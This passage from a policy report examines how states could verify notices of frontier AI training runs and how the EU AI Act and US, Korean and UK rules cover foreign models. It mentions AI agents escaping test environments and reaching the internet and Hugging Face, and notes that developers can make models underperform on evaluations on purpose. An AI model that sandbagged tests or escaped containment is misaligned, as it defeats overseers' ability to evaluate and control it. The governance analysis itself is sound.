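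Regulators may also discover an undeclared training run when the developer releases the model. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could estimate the compute used from the model's test scores, because ability rises fairly predictably with compute. A high estimate would be a reason to ask questions, but it would not prove a breach, since a distilled model can score well after a small run. This method also cannot detect a model that only the developer's staff use.

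Employees may know if a notice is false or incomplete. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but say their value depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are. If each insider independently had a 2% chance of reporting a hidden run, the chance of at least one report would be 87% with a hundred insiders and only 10% with five. Insiders are therefore more likely to report a large training run, which involves more people, than a small change to a finished model. An employee who reported to a rival government might be prosecuted as a spy, so a treaty would need to let staff report to the technical body instead.

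### What state C could check in the example notice

The example cluster would draw about 100 MW. With an error factor of 1.4, analysts in state C would probably estimate between 70 and 140 MW, or 70,000 to 140,000 chips if they knew the chip type. Utilisation could range from 20% to 60%, so 90 days of training on the whole site would use between 1.1 × 10^26 and 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. State C could conclude that the site was large enough for the declared run and that such a run would pass 10^26, but it could not confirm the figure of 3.1 × 10^26.

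The estimate would still help if a developer reported half its real chip count and half its real compute to keep the figures consistent, because the site would look too large for 50,000 chips. The developer could reply that another customer was using the other half of the chips, and state C would need the cloud provider's records to check that claim.

| Item in the notice | From outside | Only with access |
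|---|---|---|
| Dates | Whether the site was running | When this run began and ended |
| Compute | Whether the site was large enough | The total for this run |
| Data | Nothing | The number of tokens and the biological share |
| Expected capability | The model's performance after release | Test scores before release |
| Monitoring | Nothing | The day 45 results and the tools the model used |
| Cluster | Location, rough size, gas turbines | Which customer used which chips |
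| Security | Very little | Whether the site meets level 2 |
| Planned testing | Whether the two named groups confirm it | Whether they could test the model properly |
| Decision and reply | Whether public release came early | Whether training or internal use began early |
| Possible effects abroad | Which of its own hospitals use the software named | Whether the model can attack that software |

Most of the items that state C can check from outside concern the site. The items that matter most to its hospitals concern the model, and state C can check those before release only if it has access.

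### Testing the safety assessment

Arms inspectors have sometimes had an instrument that could tell a banned weapon from a permitted one. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, inspectors told them apart with a device that measured neutrons from the warheads. No device can distinguish a safe AI model from a dangerous one. Researchers are trying to explain models by studying their internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

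*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) focuses on verifying whether chips are being used for large training runs instead of verifying danger directly. A state using these methods could be certain of a run's size but still know little about the model's safety.

Other states can at least check that a test score is genuine, using a technology called confidential computing. The developer supplies its model and state C supplies its test questions, both encrypted. Each side reads the testing program beforehand, and the program releases only the result. This would also keep state C's questions from leaking into training data. Baker and colleagues mention a pilot by the UK's AI Security Institute with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that the technology is secure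 against every attack a state could make.

A genuine score can still mislead. Erben and colleagues warn that the tested model may differ from the deployed one, and that developers can make a model underperform on purpose. A fairly simple remedy for the first problem would be for the developer to include in the notice a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. Inspectors could then compare it with the deployed model's fingerprint.

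Deliberate underperformance has no comparable remedy. One partial check is to ask the developer to predict its test results before training, as the example notice does. If the forecasts are often wrong, the developer does not understand its models well, and other states should trust its safety case less. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the strictest audits, which are designed to detect active deception, are not yet feasible.

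### What remains hardest to see

Finding a large cluster is much easier than learning what it is computing. Training a model and serving customers can both keep the chips busy for weeks. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks that tamper-detecting meters could report how much energy each chip uses and how the chips communicate, but not what they compute. Total electricity use is even less informative. According to Epoch AI, large AI data centres typically use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, so state C would learn little from finding that a site ran at 70%.

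Developers can also spread work over several sites or cloud providers, so that no single provider sees the whole run. A treaty can reduce this problem by counting compute per developer instead of per site. But someone then has to combine records from several companies and perhaps several countries, some of which may not belong to the treaty.

Improvements after training leave almost no physical trace. If fine-tuning took 1% of the example run's compute, the cluster could finish it in less than a day. An outside estimate that may be wrong by 40% cannot reveal such a small change. Better tools or instructions may improve a model without further training. Repeated tests would show the improvement, but only if testers still had access to the model and knew when to test it.

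Internal deployment is similarly hidden because staff can use a new model on the same chips that serve customers. The company may not know what its own models are doing, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed, so even an honest notice can be wrong.

### Whether an unverifiable duty punishes honesty

Critics can argue that a duty nobody can verify rewards cheating, because an honest government reveals its companies' plans and makes them wait for replies, while one that sends false notices still benefits from the notices it receives. Baker and colleagues share part of this concern, as they expect states to resist limits on their own AI if they cannot trust other states to accept the same limits.

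The objection is convincing when the duty is burdensome, but less so for the short public notice. State A loses little by sending one, even if its rival lies. Lying also carries some risk, because a satellite image, an employee or the finished model may later contradict the notice. Notices also make outside evidence more useful, because analysts can match declared runs to known sites and concentrate on the large sites that remain unexplained. A site without a notice may only be serving customers, so it does not prove a breach, but other states can reasonably ask about it. If the answers are poor, Baker and colleagues suggest a focused investigation and, eventually, demands for more intrusive checks or a temporary pause.

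Partial compliance is also useful. If a rival declares seven of its ten large runs, other states get seven warnings they would otherwise have missed. This benefit disappears if those states take the absence of a notice as a sign of safety. For example, a hospital that stopped patching its software because no notice had arrived would be worse off than one that didn't know about the treaty.

How much verification a treaty needs therefore depends on what the notices are for. An emergency contact requires almost none, since other states can check the number by calling it. A warning to defenders needs little more, because a false alarm usually leads only to some unnecessary preparation. Consultation needs limited access. If state A agrees to remove the biological data, someone has to look at the data but does not have to search the country for hidden clusters.

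A standstill before public release is easy to check. A standstill on training or internal use is much harder to check, as is a ban on large runs, because a single hidden run could defeat the purpose. Mutual recognition of safety tests depends on evidence that a model is safe, and the methods for establishing that are the least developed. A treaty could start with short notices and a standstill on release, and add limits on training only after inspectors had shown in trials that they could find undeclared runs.

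## Market-access rules as a substitute for international notification

A government can also learn about foreign models without a treaty by requiring information from every developer that wants to sell in its market. Regulators of medicines and aircraft have worked this way for decades. If state C had such a law, the developer of the example run would have to send state C its test results before hospitals there could buy the model. State A would not have to agree or pass anything on, and nobody would have to prove that international law required it to.

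A rule like this depends on the developer wanting to sell in the state that imposes it. If the developer would gain less from selling in state C than it would lose by complying and revealing the information, it can stay out of that market, and state C won't get the information. The approach therefore suits large markets best, and the European Union has gone furthest with it. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also covers companies from outside the EU that offer models there.

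### From training run to EU release

The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model above a compute threshold. Article 52 (European Commission online edition) requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice must show that the model meets the threshold, but it does not have to describe possible harm in the EU or elsewhere.

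The two weeks can start when the developer learns that it will pass the threshold, so the notice can arrive before training. If the developer of the example run commits its chips on day −28 and knows then how much compute it will use, the notice is due by day −14. If it commits them on day −3, the notice is due by day 11, when the run has already used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold.

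The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, without disclosing trade secrets. Any government can read the list, so it is the closest the Act comes to a brief notice to all states. But a hospital cannot learn from a model's name on the list which software is at risk or whom to call.

Article 53 requires the developer to keep a technical file on how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. The developer must give the file to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities, but only when they ask for it. It must also give companies that build the model into their products a separate account of the model's abilities and limits, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers do not have to produce the technical file or the account for other companies unless their model poses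 systemic risk.

Article 55 also requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

### What the code of practice adds

The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary code, which independent experts finished in July 2025. Developers that sign and follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to prove compliance another way. The Commission reports in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant companies have signed.

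The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires a company to write a Framework, a document explaining how it assesses and limits systemic risk. The company must finalize the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

Two items in the Framework would interest a foreign ministry. The company must estimate when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has built so far, and state its assumptions. This forecast could reach the AI Office before the company starts training that model. The company must also describe whether and how governments influence its decisions to develop or release a model, though it may truthfully report that they have no influence.

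Before release, the company carries out a full risk assessment and sends the AI Office a Model Report on the risks and safeguards, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. If the developer of the example run had signed the code and were writing its first Framework, the calendar would look like this:

| Day | Step | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|
| −28 | The developer commits its chips and knows that it will pass the threshold | Developer |
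| −14 | Last day to notify the Commission | Commission |
| 14 | Last day to settle the Framework | Developer |
| About 21 | Last day to send the Framework | AI Office |
| Before 150 | Risk assessment and Model Report | AI Office |
| 150 | Release in the EU | The public, in part |

The AI Office gets its first notice at about the time a treaty with staged triggers would provide one. The Act is weaker than such a treaty just before release, because it has no standstill period. The developer could send the Model Report on day 149 and release the model the next morning without waiting for an answer.

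### Incidents that do not count

Signatories of the code must report a serious incident within a period that depends on the harm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from a Washington think tank, lists four deadlines:

- a major disruption to critical infrastructure: two days
- a serious breach of cybersecurity: five days
- a person's death: ten days
- harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment: fifteen days

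The company then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

All of these deadlines depend on harm that has already happened. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to one of several listed harms, so a model's escape from a test environment doesn't count if it does no damage. One of OpenAI's agents gained unintended internet access on 26 May, 46 days before the agents were inside Hugging Face. On the definition alone, OpenAI would have had nothing to report until July. Under the code, signatories are to consider near misses when they review their Frameworks, so the AI Office might eventually read about an escape, but not within fifteen days.

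The duty to report may also not cover incidents during development. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act excludes models in research and development before they reach the market. OpenAI never intended to release the main model in the Hugging Face case, so it could argue that the duty did not apply. Recital 115, part of the Act's preamble, supports the opposite reading because it refers to serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use". But recitals help courts interpret duties and cannot create them. OpenAI's argument would be weaker for the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol if the company was already selling that model in the EU.

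The EU could close much of this gap by adding escapes from test environments to the definition and stating that the definition covers models under development. Companies would then report more events that hurt nobody, but under the revised definition the AI Office would have had a reason to call OpenAI in May.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained powers to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can ask a developer for documents and other information. It can also demand access to a model to test it. Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to adopt safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

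In one respect, these powers go further than the draft articles on transboundary harm, which give an affected state no veto. The Commission can press a developer to take a model off the European market even if the developer's home government objects. But it cannot stop people elsewhere from using the model, including for cyberattacks on European hospitals.

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, the Commission sent two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and went to recipients including developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other went to more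 than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the Commission did not name the recipients or their home countries, but said it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. Chinese companies also received requests, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission could therefore question American and Chinese developers without going through Washington or Beijing. However, it sent the safety requests after the summer's incidents, so they were closer to an inquiry than to prior notification.

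In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, and the requests did not mean that any company had broken the law. By early December it appears not to have imposed any fine, compulsory evaluation or recall. The Commission prefers to start with informal talks about compliance, so the lack of penalties does not show that the rules have failed.

The AI Office may struggle to check what it receives. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect. CSIS counted about 18 models above the EU threshold in May 2026, or about two people per model, though few foreign ministries could assemble a team that large. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and a panel of 60 outside experts advises it.

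### American states and South Korea

Three American states have passed frontier-model laws that broadly resemble the EU's. CSIS finds that all of them require developers to write and publish a safety framework, assess risks and reduce them.

| Law | Models it covers | Incident reports | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, S.B. 53 | Above a threshold ten times the EU's, with the main duties for developers with $500 million in yearly revenue | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Optional |
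| New York, RAISE Act | The same test as California's | To state authorities within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Optional |
| Illinois, S.B. 315 | Frontier models | To state authorities within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Required |

None of these laws requires developers to give notice before a training run. The laws also give regulators little information about foreign models. In May 2026, only three models in Epoch AI's database exceeded the compute threshold used in California and New York, and American companies had built all three. More models may exceed it, since many developers keep their compute secret. A Chinese developer that trained a model with a tenth of the threshold compute would have no obligations to California, though it might have to notify the Commission.

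California's law covers developers' internal use of models, which the EU's law handles poorly. Large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of how they assess catastrophic risks from that use. State officials may therefore learn of a model that the EU's AI Office does not know about.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, comes closer to the EU's approach to foreign companies. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, and foreign companies above a certain size must appoint a local representative. Developers of models above a compute threshold must manage risks throughout the model's life and submit the results to the science ministry. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is negligible for a frontier developer, so South Korea would have to rely for compliance on companies'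 concern for their reputation and their Korean customers.

### A British law based on effects

A country could also claim authority over models that nobody sells there. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) reports on a meeting of experts at Oxford about how a British law could influence companies abroad. It suggests a clause covering companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom.

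Like the environmental test, the clause is based on harm rather than sales. It could cover a model that a company used only internally, or one on sale everywhere except Britain. But a company with no British staff, customers or property could ignore a British demand. Caputo and colleagues treat the clause as a backstop. They warn against extending domestic power too far abroad, and say Britain should rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it can, while keeping the power to act directly in an emergency.

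They also hope for a "London Effect", in which a well-designed British law shapes what companies do elsewhere. For open-weight developers, whose models are harder to regulate, they propose free evaluations and safety certificates as incentives to take part. A small developer might welcome free tests, and Britain would learn about the model before its release without having to threaten the developer.

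Nearly two years later, the British government's AI update of September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill.

### Models that never reach the market

Market-access rules are least effective for the models that other states may most want to know about. A developer that trains a model for its own staff, or for its home government's intelligence agencies, has no foreign customers to lose. A company could also use its most dangerous model only in its home country and sell a weaker one in the EU, in which case the Act would require documents only for the weaker model.

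The home government can take the model off the market too, as the US government did with Fable 5 in June 2026. That order came after the launch, so the EU should already have received any notice or Model Report it was due. If the order had come before the launch, Anthropic could have argued that it owed no report because the model was not entering the EU market.

Small states gain little from such rules on their own. If a developer would earn €5 million a year in state C but complying would cost it €22 million, mostly because rivals might learn its plans, it would leave. State C might still benefit if the developer applied its European safeguards everywhere, which lawyers call the "Brussels effect". CSIS doubts that this effect explains the similarity between European and American rules, because President Biden's 2023 order was the first influential text and many of the same experts and companies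 shaped the later laws on both sides of the Atlantic.

A state outside the market also can't see developers' documents, because Article 53 requires the authorities to keep them confidential. In a case like the Medicare portal, the Commission might know about an incident before the Australian government did, and the Act does not clearly require the Commission to notify it. The environmental procedure, by contrast, requires notifying the state at risk, whether or not that state is a valuable market.

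Retaliation is another danger. In September 2025, President Trump threatened a trade investigation after the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion. The EU still fined the company another €890 million in July 2026 under its digital competition law. But a country that sells most of its exports to the United States might drop its AI law after the first threat.

### Sharing files and pooling markets

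Regulators could reduce the information problem by sharing what they receive. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with authorities in other countries with which it has a confidentiality agreement. Under such an agreement, the Commission could warn Australia about an incident or tell South Korea that a large run was about to start. Caputo and colleagues propose a wider system in which evaluators and regulators assure one another that models are safe. They acknowledge that no single state can create such a system.

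Developers might tell EU regulators less if they expected those regulators to share the information with thirty other governments. The agreement could therefore cover only warnings and the contents of a short notice, and exclude the technical file.

Middle powers, which have sizeable markets but few frontier developers, could also set joint conditions for access. In the same invented example, thirty states worth €5 million each would together be worth €150 million a year to the developer. If they accepted one common form and complying still cost €22 million, the developer would stay. Even if American pressure made 25 states leave the group, the remaining five would be worth €25 million, still slightly more than the cost of complying. Trager and colleagues' certification scheme would also use market access as leverage, but against states.

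A joint condition would give thirty recipients the file. If each had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 26%, so the members would do better to let one office hold the full file and send the others a summary. They could also send the summary to states outside the group, which would take almost no effort and would reach countries too poor to interest a developer.

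A group of states could apply its market-access conditions to the company instead of the product. A developer that wanted to sell any model to the group would have to notify it of every frontier run, including runs for internal use. This would cover a company that sold a weak model abroad and kept a strong one for its staff. The developer's home government might forbid it to report internal runs on national security grounds, and the group would then have to drop the condition or lose the product. A military laboratory, or a company that sells only at home, would have no reason to notify the group. Other states could get advance notice of those models only from the developer's home government.
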